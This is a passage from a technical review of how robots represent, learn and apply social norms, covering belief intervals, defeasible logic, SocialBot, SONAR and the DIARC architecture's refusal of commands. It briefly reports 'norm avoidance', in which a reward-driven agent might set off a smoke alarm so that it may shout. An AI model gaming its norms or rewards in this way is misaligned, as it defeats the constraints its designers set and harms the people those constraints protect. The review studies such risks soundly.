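Dempster-Shafer theory can make this problem worse, because evidence may support any set of hypotheses, such as "one of these three combinations is correct". With 14 norms there are 2 to the power 16,384 such sets, a number with almost 5,000 digits. A program can only handle this by storing just the few sets that have evidence for them.

Splitting norms by context keeps k, the number of norms in each frame, small. Eight scenes with 14 actions each make 112 norms for a single operator. One frame containing all 112 would have 2¹¹² hypotheses, or about 5 × 10³³, while eight separate frames have 8 × 2¹⁴ in total, or 131,072.

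The combinations let the program record dependencies between norms, such as that yelling is also forbidden wherever talking is. However, when every source gives a plain yes or no about every action, the answers about one norm do not affect the update for another, so fourteen separate intervals would produce the same result as 16,384 hypotheses. Combinations could be worth the extra computation when answers are missing and the program has to estimate them from related norms.

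### The checkout desk

Separate frames work well for a library and a beach, but less well for a library and its checkout desk, where people talk. If the robot treats the desk as part of the library, conversations there lower its confidence that talking is forbidden among the shelves. Sarathy and colleagues describe two learners who reach opposite conclusions about the same library in this way.

If the robot instead gives the desk its own frame, it has to learn the desk's norms from scratch, including the ban on yelling that it already has for the library. This is because the definition of a norm frame doesn't provide for passing norms from a place to its parts. The hierarchy that Ghanadan mentions would help, since the desk could inherit all the library's norms except the one about talking.

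Splitting norms into finer contexts saves computation, but it also means the robot needs more evidence to learn them. Ten places, three times of day, four roles and five activities make 600 possible contexts. The demonstration in the companion paper used answers from 30 people for each context. At that rate, 600 contexts would need 18,000 sets of answers for permissions alone.

It may not be clear where one context ends and another begins. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) suggest that people and robots may have to negotiate what counts as a context for norms.

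### From the library into the boardroom

The main demonstration in Sarathy and colleagues' paper concerns uncertainty about context. Two simulated agents move from the general area of a library into a boardroom and learn which of six actions are permitted in each. Agent 1 always knows where it is, but Agent 2 is temporarily unsure near the threshold, so it counts its observations there towards both contexts, to different degrees. Both agents' observations were yes-or-no answers from the second experiment, so neither agent had to interpret anyone's behaviour.

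| Permission | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

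Agent 1 learned different norms for the same action in different places, as the researchers had hoped. Its interval contains the survey figure for all ten permissions that had data. Agent 1 drew no conclusion about the other two, drinking in the library and using computers in the boardroom, for which nobody had answered the question. Agent 2's interval contains the survey figure for only four of the ten, though some of the others miss narrowly. Agent 2 also drew conclusions about the two permissions without data.

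Agent 2 was also more confident. For the four actions with data in both places, its intervals were about 0.22 wide, compared with about 0.37 for Agent 1. Sarathy and colleagues had expected uncertainty about the context to make an agent less certain about the norms, but they had also expected the extra observations to narrow its intervals, and this second effect was stronger. This is dangerous in a robot because an engineer who looked only at the widths would trust the wrong agent. A safer rule would leave part of each doubtful observation uncommitted, so that doubt about the context widened the interval.

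The paper also claims that the uncertainty left at the end reflects imperfect agreement among people, but the figures don't support this. Agent 1's interval is 0.37 wide both for reading in the library, which everyone accepted, and for talking there, on which people were split. This is expected, because under the update rule the width depends only on the number and weight of the answers.

The demonstration only produces learned intervals, so a designer would still have to decide how a robot should act on them. The robot could act if the whole interval is above 0.5, refuse if the whole interval is below 0.5, and otherwise ask someone or apply a closure rule. Agent 1 would then ask before talking in the library, while Agent 2 would talk without asking. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that agents could compare what they have learned and count as agreeing if their intervals overlap. By that test,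 these two agents agree about talking in the library, because their intervals overlap from 0.57 to 0.64.

*What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020) reports an experiment that used the same notation on a physical robot, the humanoid Pepper. The experimenters drove Pepper through two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens at Pennsylvania State University. Pepper correctly labelled four of the five new kinds of location as unknown, and correctly identified four of the five locations of a kind it had already seen. At each location it could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about whether an action such as walking or talking loudly was permitted, and the experimenter typed answers based on the earlier studies. A first "no" produced the interval [0, 0] and a first "yes" produced [1, 1], so Pepper went from ignorance to certainty after a single answer.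 If a "yes" in a second library contradicted a "no" in the first, the interval became [0, 0.5]. The update rule of Sarathy and colleagues could not produce that interval, because from [0, 0] it raises both ends equally. Pepper learned that it may not capture images in a bathroom after it had already filmed one to identify the location. It did not use the norms to choose its actions, which Ayub and Wagner left for future work.

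## Norms that can be overridden or hold to a degree: SocialBot and SONAR

The checkout desk is awkward to represent with norm frames because all the library's norms apply there except the one about talking. Defeasible norms make this easier because they hold unless an exception or a stronger norm overrides them. A designer can apply the library's norms to the desk and add only an exception for talking.

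### Three rules for a library

Suppose a library has three rules:

- **Quiet rule:** talking is forbidden in the library.
- **Desk rule:** staff may talk at the desk.
- **Fire rule:** if there is a fire, everyone must shout.

The designer gives the desk rule and the fire rule priority over the quiet rule, but doesn't need to rank the first two against each other, because a librarian who shouts a warning complies with both. The program also needs a constitutive norm that shouting counts as talking, or it will not detect that the fire rule and the quiet rule conflict.

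| Situation | Rules that apply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A reader is among the shelves | Quiet | The reader must not talk |
| A librarian is at the desk | Quiet, desk | The librarian may talk |
| A reader is among the shelves and there is a fire | Quiet, fire | The reader must shout |

A new rule can remove an earlier conclusion, just as the fire does. Adding the desk rule stops the program from concluding that the librarian must keep quiet, even though the quiet rule is unchanged.

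Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning. In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, so the designer would have to rewrite the quiet rule for every exception. Forgetting one could produce a contradiction, from which a classical prover can derive any statement. If the designer of a defeasible system forgets to rank the fire rule above the quiet rule, the program usually draws neither rule's conclusion. This is still dangerous in a fire, but it does not affect the program's other conclusions.

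Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) makes this precise. A DDL theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which specifies which rules override others. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which uses DDL to guide a learning program, distinguishes strict rules, defeasible rules and defeaters. A strict rule, such as "librarians are staff", has no exceptions. A defeater only blocks a conclusion. For example, "during a public reading, the ban on talking may not apply" would stop the program from concluding that talking is forbidden, but it would not establish that talking is permitted.

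### When one person's instructions conflict

The library's designer ranked the rules by hand. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) instead determines which instruction prevails from what each one covers and when the person gave it. Olson's calculus records what someone has said and uses it to infer what they currently want. When they say something new, the program repeats the inference without changing the old statements.

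The inference uses the relations between general and specific actions. Prohibitions pass down to more specific actions, so "do not cook" also forbids cooking vegetables. Obligations pass up to more general ones, so "you must cook vegetables" implies "you must cook". In standard deontic logic, the same principle turns a duty to deliver the medicine into the absurd duty to deliver it or throw it away. Olson's calculus avoids that example because its behaviours cannot contain "or".

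Two norms can conflict only where their contexts overlap. Olson then sorts conflicts by how the two behaviours are related:

| Conflict | Behaviours | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The same | "You must help cook on Monday", then "You cannot help cook in the morning" | Helping is forbidden on Monday morning, because the later norm prevails |
| Indirect | One includes the other | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | The robot may share the records, but may not tell the husband about prescriptions, whichever statement came first |
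| Intersecting | They partly overlap | "You may share my preferences about juice" and "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" | The robot may tell anyone except Socrates about juice, whichever statement came first |

Olson and colleagues simplified the calculus for use in a planner, where an obligation counts as a permission. Under their rules for prohibitive closure, a permission prevails over a prohibition only if the person stated the permission later and it covers the same behaviour as the prohibition, or part of it. Otherwise, the prohibition prevails.

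The order of instructions therefore matters in some cases. If a patient called Karli says "Do not share my medical records" and then "You must share my health conditions with my children", the robot may tell the children. If she says them in the opposite order, it may not tell anyone.

The test also makes a specific prohibition hard to remove. Suppose Karli forbids the robot to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and a year later says it may share her medical records with anyone. The robot will still refuse to tell him until she lifts that ban. This caution is sensible for medical privacy, but it would annoy someone whose cleaning robot still avoided the bedroom after being told it may clean everywhere.

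Lawyers have a maxim that the more specific norm prevails. Olson argues that the calculus doesn't need it, because a specific norm that prevails whatever the order doesn't contradict the general one. For instance, "You must cook on Monday" leaves open how to cook, so it is consistent with "helping to cook is optional".

The planner's version relies on the stronger assumption that a permission covers every more specific act. From "You may share my preferences", the planner infers that it may share any preference with anyone. Olson acknowledges that this inference is unsound in the usual semantics of deontic logic and will sometimes have undesirable results, but considers it reasonably safe because people can add exceptions. Exceptions protect secrets poorly, since the robot may tell a patient's secret to her employer before she thinks to add one.

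### SocialBot answers a question

SocialBot is a program without a body that talks to members of a computer science department through Microsoft Teams. It learns which food, drinks and academic topics they like, and passes this on if they allow it. It runs on Companion, a cognitive architecture from Kenneth Forbus's group at Northwestern University that combines a large knowledge base with a reasoning engine and a planner. SocialBot stores each user's preferences and norms in a separate part of the knowledge base, so that user's norms govern information about them.

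Suppose that Karli has said she likes AI and that SocialBot must share her likes about AI. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up what Karli likes and finds AI. If it had found nothing, it would have replied "I don't know".
2. It creates a temporary set of facts describing an imaginary event in which it tells Jan that Karli likes AI.
3. It checks which of Karli's norms cover that event, and whether a prohibition defeats the permission.
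4. It can prove that Karli permits the act, so it answers Jan. Otherwise it would have said "Sorry, I can't say".

The order of these steps reveals information. A clinic robot using the same plan would answer "I don't know" when asked about a healthy patient's illnesses, but "Sorry, I can't say" when the patient was ill. Checking permission before looking up the answer would prevent this.

SocialBot uses prohibitive closure, so silence means no. The table compares the effects of the two closure rules on Karli's information:

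| What Karli has said | SocialBot may share under prohibitive closure | SocialBot may share under permissive closure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | Her prescriptions, with her husband | Everything |
| "Do not share my medical records" | Nothing | Everything except her medical records |
| The ban on sharing records, then the permission for her husband | Her prescriptions, with her husband | Everything, including her medical records |

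The last result is surely not what Karli meant. It follows from the rule for permissive closure as printed in the thesis, under which a later, narrower permission cancels the whole prohibition. The rule lacks a condition that the permission must cover the act in question, and adding one would fix it. Olson and colleagues prove their theorems only for prohibitive closure and state that the theorems also hold for permissive closure, which may be why the problem went unnoticed.

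The theorems establish which norm prevails in each kind of conflict. Olson and colleagues also conclude from them that the program can never infer that an act is both permissible and impermissible. This follows almost automatically under prohibitive closure, because an act counts as impermissible exactly when the program cannot prove it permissible.

To test the software, the researchers wrote 1,536 short dialogues. In each, one user states two preferences and two norms, and another user then asks about the preferences. SocialBot gave the right answer every time. The researchers had also decided which answers were right, so the result shows that the software follows the calculus, but not that people who give such instructions mean what the calculus infers. The test covered only one kind of act and two norms at a time.

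Olson warns that the original calculus might never finish, because it may have to consider infinitely many statements that could defeat a norm. The software instead searches only the norms the user has stated, and represents each one as a list of simple facts joined by "and". With 100 permissions and 100 prohibitions, it would compare at most 10,000 pairs, although each comparison requires small proofs of its own.

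SocialBot considers only one person's norms at a time. It has no way to decide what to do if Karli wants her diagnosis kept secret and her doctor wants the robot to tell a nurse.

### A legal layer over a robot arm

DDL can also act as a supervisor that checks the actions another program proposes. The rules stay readable even if the other program is a learned one that nobody fully understands. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells.

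The cube is forbidden to enter the centre cell, but a green sign permits it to enter, and this permission overrides the ban. To turn the sign green, the arm must first push the cube to a yellow checkpoint without crossing the centre. If the cube has entered the centre illegally, a contrary-to-duty norm requires it to leave. DDL can express the ban and this fallback duty as a single rule.

For each push the planner considers, a learned model predicts the result from camera images, and a second program estimates the cube's position from the prediction. Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the robot on 400 runs each:

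| Version | What it does with an illegal push | Reached the goal | Obeyed the ban on the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | Adds a penalty worth 6.7 cm of progress | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Social | Discards the push | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Discarding illegal pushes made the robot comply with the law far more often, but it still broke the ban in about a third of runs. Perception errors caused most of these failures. When the researchers gave the social version the cube's true position, it complied in 93% of runs. The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, in cells 13.3 cm wide. In 68 of the 129 cases where the fallback rule required the social version to leave the centre, the cube was not there. Treating the cube as 4 cm larger recovered most of the loss, raising compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%.

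The compliance rate also depended on how the ban was worded. The social version obeyed the ban in 94.8% of the same runs if it applies to the cube's midpoint, and in 65.5% if it applies to the whole cube. A library would similarly have to decide whether a robot has entered a room when only its front wheels are over the threshold.

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule midway through each run that required the cube to return to its starting cell. They also switched the sign back to white, which withdrew any permission to be in the centre. They did not have to retrain the robot. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 114 of those it had left by the next step.

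The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner spent 12.5 seconds on each action. The short reasoning time is consistent with Michael Maher's 2001 proof that the time needed to draw all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory grows only in proportion to the theory's size. Like LTL, however, propositional DDL has no variables.

Exceptions create a different problem when the supervised program learns from rewards. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a learner whose advisors exchange arguments about whether a norm applies. One argument can defeat a norm and another can reinstate it. For example, a fire alarm suspends the quiet rule, but the news that the alarm is only a test restores the rule. The thesis also describes the risk of "norm avoidance", in which the learner finds ways around the norms. A robot rewarded for fast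 announcements might learn to set off the smoke alarm so that it may shout.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a logic without defeasible rules and searches for the most rewarding policy among those that satisfy every norm. It does not yet handle conflicts between norms, which are the main reason for using DDL.

### SONAR: from two metres to a quiet voice

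The robot arm's rules treat "in the centre cell" as either true or false, but many social norms depend on conditions without a sharp boundary, such as standing close to someone. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) handles such conditions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. It combines fuzzy logic with the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which the robot chooses actions using its beliefs about the world, its desires (goals) and its intentions (plans it has begun to carry out).

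Suppose a person stands 2 metres from the robot. In one of the paper's examples, this distance is "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2. SONAR turns it into a speaking volume in five steps:

1. Every 0.2 seconds, a program collects the latest sensor data, including the distance.
2. Membership functions, which assign a degree to each possible measurement, convert 2 metres into "low" (0.8) and "medium" (0.2).
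3. Interpretation rules link low distance to a personal situation and medium distance to a social one. The situation is therefore personal to degree 0.8 and social to degree 0.2.
4. Further rules require a low volume in personal situations and a medium volume in social ones.
5. The program combines the two requirements into one number and sends it to the loudspeaker with the sentence.

If "low" meant 30% of full volume and "medium" 60%, a simple weighted average would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36%. SONAR combines ranges of volumes instead of single values, but its result also falls between low and medium. As the person steps back, the robot gradually gets louder, whereas a rule with a fixed cut-off would change its volume suddenly.

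Compromise works badly when one rule should override the other. In the experiments described below, the robot acts as a subordinate when someone puts on a captain's hat, and one rule requires subordinates to speak loudly. If the captain leans in to share a secret, another rule requires the robot to speak quietly. Blending the two would give a medium volume, which suits neither situation. A defeasible rule could instead give secrecy priority.

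SONAR's obligations and prohibitions are all-or-nothing. One obligation requires the robot to greet a person who is at a social distance and whom it has not yet greeted. Unlike an obligation in SocialBot, this one creates a goal, so the robot asks for the person's name and how their day is going. A prohibition prevents the robot from raising any other topic first. The greeting rule checks for a yes-or-no belief that the person is at a social distance, so the software must first convert the degrees into a yes or no.

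### How SONAR learns what "medium" means

A medium distance in one society may seem close in another, so SONAR can adjust its membership functions. Each function is a trapezoid, with a degree of 1 across a central range called the core and sides that fall to 0. Once the robot has recorded enough situations of one kind, such as social ones, it widens the scale to include every distance it has measured. It then shifts the core towards the average distance and adjusts the core's width towards the standard deviation, a measure of how much the distances vary.

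Suppose the core of "medium" distance runs from 1.2 to 1.8 metres, but people in social conversations stand 1 metre apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The target core is then 0.85 to 1.15 metres. The robot still follows the same rules, but "medium distance" now means standing closer.

This learning has two weaknesses. First, the robot decides which situations are social using its current rules, which depend on distance. In a society where friends chat at half a metre, it may classify every chat as personal and never correct its estimate of social distance, unless other cues show that the situation is social. Second, it learns from what people do without checking what they expect of one another. If visitors crowd around the robot out of curiosity, it could learn to stand too close to everyone.

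Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested this adaptation only in computer simulations, where the robot needed relatively little data to learn suitable behaviour for different societies. They switched it off for their experiment with people, partly because each participant came for only one session.

In that experiment, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology each talked to two versions of a small humanoid robot, Nao. One version used SONAR's norms, while the other replied with whatever its language model produced. Participants greeted the robot, put on the captain's hat, told it a secret, showed interest in an object and said goodbye. They found the conversations with the SONAR version more positive and enjoyable, and trusted that version more.

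It is hard to say how much of this was due to norms, because the SONAR version also asked questions, gestured, used people's names and followed their gaze, while the other version did none of these things on its own initiative. A fairer comparison would have given both versions these abilities and removed only the norms from one. The sample was also narrow, since 68% of participants were PhD students or researchers.

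### Four meanings of a number

A robot should use SONAR's 0.8 for low distance, a penalty weight and a belief value in different ways, even though they look similar.

| Meaning | Example | What the robot should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of breaking the norm | The vacuum cleaner's weight of 200 for damage | Add it to the cost of any plan that breaks the norm |
| Confidence that the norm exists | The belief interval [0.9, 1] for "yelling is forbidden" | Ask or observe more if it is low |
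| Degree to which the norm's condition holds | SONAR's 0.8 for "low distance" | Adjust the strength of its response |
| Rank against other norms | The fire rule above the quiet rule | Choose which norm applies in a conflict |

Suppose a hospital robot can get past an obstruction either by sounding its horn or by pushing an oxygen trolley aside. It is 95% sure that staff forbid horns on the ward and 60% sure that they forbid robots from touching the trolley. If it uses these confidences as penalties, it pushes the trolley, because 0.6 is less than 0.95. But if the penalty is 1 for breaking the horn rule and 1,000 for breaking the trolley rule, the expected penalties are 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the horn and 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 for the trolley, so it should sound the horn.

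Treating a degree as a confidence causes a different error. Olson's software accepts a community-wide norm only if the midpoint of the norm's belief interval is at least 0.9. A robot that applied this threshold to SONAR's 0.8 would conclude that there was no norm about quiet speech, and might talk at full volume to someone 2 metres away. Asking more people wouldn't help, because nobody doubts the norm or the distance.

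Ranks also work poorly as penalties, because they only give the order of the rules. Suppose a designer numbers the quiet rule 1, the desk rule 2 and the fire rule 3. During a fire, the robot uses these numbers as penalties and counts the quiet rule once for each reader it would disturb. With four readers nearby, shouting has a penalty of 4 and silence has a penalty of 3, so the robot stays silent.

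The robot arm handled whether a norm was overridden separately from whether it was worth breaking. The superiority relation first determined whether the ban on the centre was in force. The deviant version then checked whether a shortcut's benefit exceeded its 6.7 cm penalty.

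## Refusing commands: norm checks in the DIARC architecture

SocialBot can refuse only questions about what somebody likes. A robot that takes spoken orders may receive any command, including ones it cannot carry out, ones from people it need not obey and ones that would hurt someone. Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University has worked on refusing such commands in DIARC. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, Scheutz says he started implementing normative reasoning for robots in 2014.

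In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that nobody should object to a robot refusing a command it cannot carry out. Refusals for social or moral reasons are disputed. They imagine robots that have no such reasons to refuse. One tears a plank off a neighbour's fence when a builder asks for one more. Another, in a care home, follows a resident to their room when it should have stayed in the common area.

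### From speech to action

DIARC consists of separate programs, called components, that run in parallel and exchange messages. Developers choose a set of components to suit each robot and task. Each component advertises the actions it makes possible. For example, the speech component advertises speaking, and the component that controls the body advertises walking or grasping. Components can join or leave while the robot is running, which changes the actions it can perform.

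A command such as "Give me the mug" passes through most of the architecture:

1. The speech recogniser converts the sound into text.
2. The parser converts the text into a logical formula, with a placeholder for "the mug".
3. The pragmatics component works out what the speaker intends, which matters most for indirect requests such as "Can you bring me a coffee?" For the mug, the result is want(human, did(self, give(human, mug))), meaning that the person wants it to be true that the robot has given them the mug.
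4. The reference resolution component uses the robot's perception and memory to find out which mug the person means.
5. The dialogue manager queries other components to decide whether to accept the command.
6. The goal manager looks for an action, or a sequence of actions, that would achieve the goal, and carries it out.

Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, call the goal manager the "central executive" of DIARC's high-level cognition. It also chooses between competing goals. But it does not hold all the norms, which different versions of DIARC keep in different places:

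| Place | What it contains | When DIARC consults it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief component | Rules about duties, ownership and harm | When the dialogue manager asks whether to adopt a goal |
| Action definitions | Conditions that must hold before an action, such as safety | When the robot checks whether it can and should perform the action |
| Goal manager's list | Forbidden actions and states | Before each action |

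### What a command has to pass

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for accepting a command to do X:

- **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do X.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do X, both normally and at the moment.
- **Goal priority and timing:** it is able to do X right now.
- **Social role and obligation:** its role obliges it to do X.
- **Normative permissibility:** doing X violates no norm.

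The software checks these out of order. The dialogue manager first queries the goal manager for a plan or script (a stored sequence of actions) for X. It next queries the belief component about whether the robot should adopt X as a goal, which covers obligation and permissibility. It then checks whether the goal manager's attempt at X has failed, and why, so the robot discovers some physical obstacles by trying.

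Seven rules cover obligation and permissibility. Here r is the robot, h the person, a any agent and g the goal.

| Rule | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | obl(r, g) ∧ ¬per(r, ¬g) ⇒ goal(r, g) | The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and has no permission not to |
| 2 | obl₁(r, h, g) ∨ … ∨ oblₙ(r, h, g) ⇒ obl(r, g) | One role that creates the obligation is enough |
| 3 | want(h, g) ∧ isSuperiorOf(h, r) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(g) ⇒ obl₁(r, h, g) | A supervisor's wish creates an obligation, except for goals reserved for administrators |
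| 4 | want(h, g) ∧ role(h, adminOf(r)) ∧ isAdminGoal(g) ⇒ obl₂(r, h, g) | An administrator's wish creates an obligation for the reserved goals |
| 5 | unsafe(g) ⇒ per(a, ¬g), for every a | Everyone may decline an unsafe goal |
| 6 | hasEffect(g, possibly(harmed(a))), for some a ⇒ unsafe(g) | A goal is unsafe if it might harm anyone |
| 7 | ahead(noSupport) ∧ no exception ⇒ hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self))) | Walking a metre forward might harm the robot if there is nothing to walk on, unless an exception applies |

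In standard deontic logic, the second half of rule 1's condition would be redundant because it follows from the first. In DIARC, the robot's role produces the obligation and ethical principles produce the permission, so both can hold at once. When they do, the permission always overrides the obligation, and the robot does not adopt the goal.

The rules remove the robot's obligation to obey a command, but they don't prohibit any action. If the robot itself formed the goal of walking off a table, rule 5 would only allow it to stay on the table, not require it to.

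The rules also do not weigh one harm against another. Briggs and colleagues retell Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot on Mercury circles a deposit of selenium because its crew has ordered it to fetch some but the vapours there would damage it. In their improved version, the robot first refuses, then goes when an engineer explains that the crew may die without the selenium. The 2015 rules could not produce this reversal, because the danger to the crew does not make the trip safer for the robot. The goal stays unsafe unless a designer has written an exception for emergencies.

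### Three orders to walk off a table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rules on a Nao robot standing on a table. The robot sat down and stood up when a person told it to. The person then ordered it three times to walk forward, towards the edge. Before the third order, the person promised to catch it.

| Order to walk | Relevant beliefs beforehand | Does rule 1 apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
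| First | None | Yes | The robot adopts the goal, but its sonar detects the edge and the goal fails |
| Second | No support ahead | No | The robot refuses because walking is unsafe |
| Third | No support ahead, but the person will catch it | Yes | The robot walks |

When the robot is first given the order, it has no belief that suggests danger, so it adopts the goal. The walking script activates the sonar, which detects no surface in front of the robot. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and adds ahead(noSupport) to the robot's beliefs, along with a note that this caused the failure. The dialogue manager finds the note, and the robot explains that it cannot walk because there is no support ahead.

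The second order fails earlier. Rule 7 now derives a possible harm from ahead(noSupport), so the goal is unsafe under rule 6, and rule 5 permits the robot to decline it. Rule 1 no longer applies, so the goal never reaches the goal manager. The robot now answers, "But, it is unsafe."

After the promise, the robot obeys, even though the edge is still there and nothing in the demonstration removes the robot's belief about it. Briggs and Scheutz do not trace this step, but the exception in rule 7 is the obvious explanation. If the promise counts as an exception, the robot can no longer infer that walking might harm it. It then can't infer that the goal is unsafe or that it may decline, so the person's wish is again enough for it to obey. Rule 7 is therefore defeasible, like the library's ban on talking.

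This explanation is incomplete, because the sonar check in the walking script stopped the first attempt before rule 7 was used. The sonar should still detect the edge at the third order, so the promise must also affect the script somehow. The published rules also don't check whether the person is willing or able to catch the robot.

### Four refusals and their reasons

In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) describe a robot that is harder to persuade because it believes only people it trusts. They present four dialogues, one for each question they want a robot to consider: whether the speaker has the authority to give the command, whether the robot can carry it out, whether the robot is obliged or permitted to do so, and whether the command conforms to norms.

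| Command | Reason the robot gives | Where the refusal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a mug | The mug belongs to Ravenna, and the robot needs her permission | A rule about ownership and a condition on "give" |
| Do a squat | It does not know how to squat; after a lesson, it does not know how to crouch | A missing action script |
| Walk backward | It has no rear sensors; it does not trust the person who says the area is safe | Conditions on "move back" and "believe a fact" |
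| Release a knife | Releasing it is unsafe | A rule about harm and a safety condition on every action |

The ownership rule is

belongsTo(x, y) ∧ ¬past(permitted(y, r, did(r, use(x)))) → ¬isProper(did(r, use(x))).

The robot has a rule that if an object belongs to someone who has not permitted the robot to use it, then using it is not proper. The action "give" requires that using the object be proper, so the robot refuses to give it. To explain the refusal, the robot translates the "if" part of the rule into English. This improves on the 2015 system, whose explanation function Briggs and Scheutz wrote by hand.

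In the squat dialogue, the robot refuses a command without giving the real reason. A person teaches the robot, which has wheels and no legs, to squat in four steps (raise your arms, crouch down, stand up, lower your arms), and it answers "Okay" to each. When the person then asks it to squat, the robot searches the new script for steps it cannot perform, finds "crouch down" and replies that it does not know how to crouch. Scheutz and colleagues explain that the real obstacle is physical. The robot would have said so if its knowledge base had contained the fact that it cannot crouch. Its actual answer could lead the person to try teaching it to crouch, which would not help.

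Before walking backward, the robot must either have rear sensors or believe that the area behind it is safe. When a person says the area is safe, DIARC treats this as a request to believe a fact, which requires trust in the speaker. If the robot lacks that trust, it replies that it does not trust the person. Scheutz and colleagues concede that this reply might offend people, and that revealing to a stranger which people the robot trusts could help an impostor.

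In the last dialogue, the robot is holding a knife in front of a person. It obeys an order to raise its arms but refuses to release the knife. One rule states that letting go of a knife with raised arms and a human in front might harm that human, and another states that any action with a possibly harmful effect is unsafe. No rule covers the first order, although obeying it creates the danger.

The dialogues also differ in what the robot does when it lacks proof. It walks backward only if it can establish that the area is safe, but it would release the knife unless it could prove that doing so was unsafe. The published rules do not specify a default for the mug. If the robot has to prove that using an object is proper, it will refuse to hand over anything whose ownership it cannot determine. A robot allowed to use any object unless it can prove the use improper may tear a plank off a fence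 because it has not been told who owns the fence.

In all four cases, the robot refuses because it cannot establish that a condition for the action is met. This lets DIARC explain very different refusals in the same way, but it also makes every norm a hard constraint, like a physical inability to act. Scheutz and colleagues write that a robot should weigh a norm against its obligation to obey when the two conflict, but none of the dialogues requires it to. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) describes a first attempt at handling dilemmas in which every action breaks a norm. The system consults a separate ethical reasoner and records the robot's actions so that the robot can justify them afterwards.

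### A list of things never to do

Jackson and colleagues describe a simpler check that the goal manager already had before their work. Designers give the goal manager a list of forbidden actions and states. It never takes a forbidden action, or one known to directly cause a forbidden state.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) describes a simulated robot that can fetch or destroy objects and has a list of forbidden actions and states. Destroying any object is a forbidden action. Having fetched a particular fragile vase is a forbidden state, so the robot may fetch a mug but not that vase. DIARC counts "the robot has done X" as an effect of every action X, so a designer can forbid one instance of an action without forbidding the others.

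The list applies everywhere. Shouting is acceptable on a beach but not in a library, and a list without contexts has to forbid it in both places or in neither. Jackson and colleagues add that contexts would have been little use to the old goal manager, because it could not continuously determine from perception where the robot was.

The check also looks only one step ahead. Suppose a hospital robot has to bring soup to a patient, and the only route leads through a room it must not enter. Lifting the pot and driving down the corridor are both allowed, so the robot doesn't detect the problem until it has carried the soup to the door. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2015 system, which considered only the commanded action and not what the robot might have to do later. They replaced the step-by-step check with a planner that applies norms to the whole plan.

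The check also misses omissions. A designer could list "the nurse has not heard the alarm" as a forbidden state, but the goal manager checks the list only when it is about to act, so a robot that stood still while the alarm rang would never trigger the check.

### Asking which cash box to steal

The order of DIARC's components caused a different problem. DIARC resolved references before it checked norms, so when a command was ambiguous, the robot asked what the person meant before checking whether it should obey. In Jackson and Williams's example, a man alone in an office tells the robot to steal the cash box, and the robot asks whether he means the green one or the red one. Stealing is on its forbidden list, so it would refuse either way, but the question implies that it is willing to steal at least one of them.

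Jackson and Williams changed the order. For each possible meaning, the software now makes a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge and the state of the world, and simulates carrying out the command there. The robot's reply depends on how many meanings turn out to be both permissible and feasible:

- **None:** it explains why it cannot carry out any of them.
- **One:** it states that it assumes this meaning, and starts.
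- **Several:** it asks the person to choose among those only.

When told to get "the vase", the robot fetches a plastic one and explains that it may not fetch the fragile one. The simulation assumes that every action succeeds, so it would not predict that the robot might drop the vase. Scheutz has patented a related method, which tests behaviour in a copy of the robot's operating system and can override the robot's actions or shut it down.

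To test the new replies, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 people one of two videos of the cash-box scene. Those who saw the robot refuse rated it more intelligent and its reply more appropriate than those who saw it ask which box. They were also less inclined to think the robot considered the theft permissible, or to consider it permissible themselves. The evidence for this last effect was strong, though the weakest of the four. The data were 18.7 times as likely if the refusal lowered the ratings as if it made no difference.

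The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the other video ended with the question. In real use, the man would have picked a box and the robot would then have refused. Jackson and Williams doubt that including this exchange would have removed the differences, but they did not test it.

### How good is the evidence?

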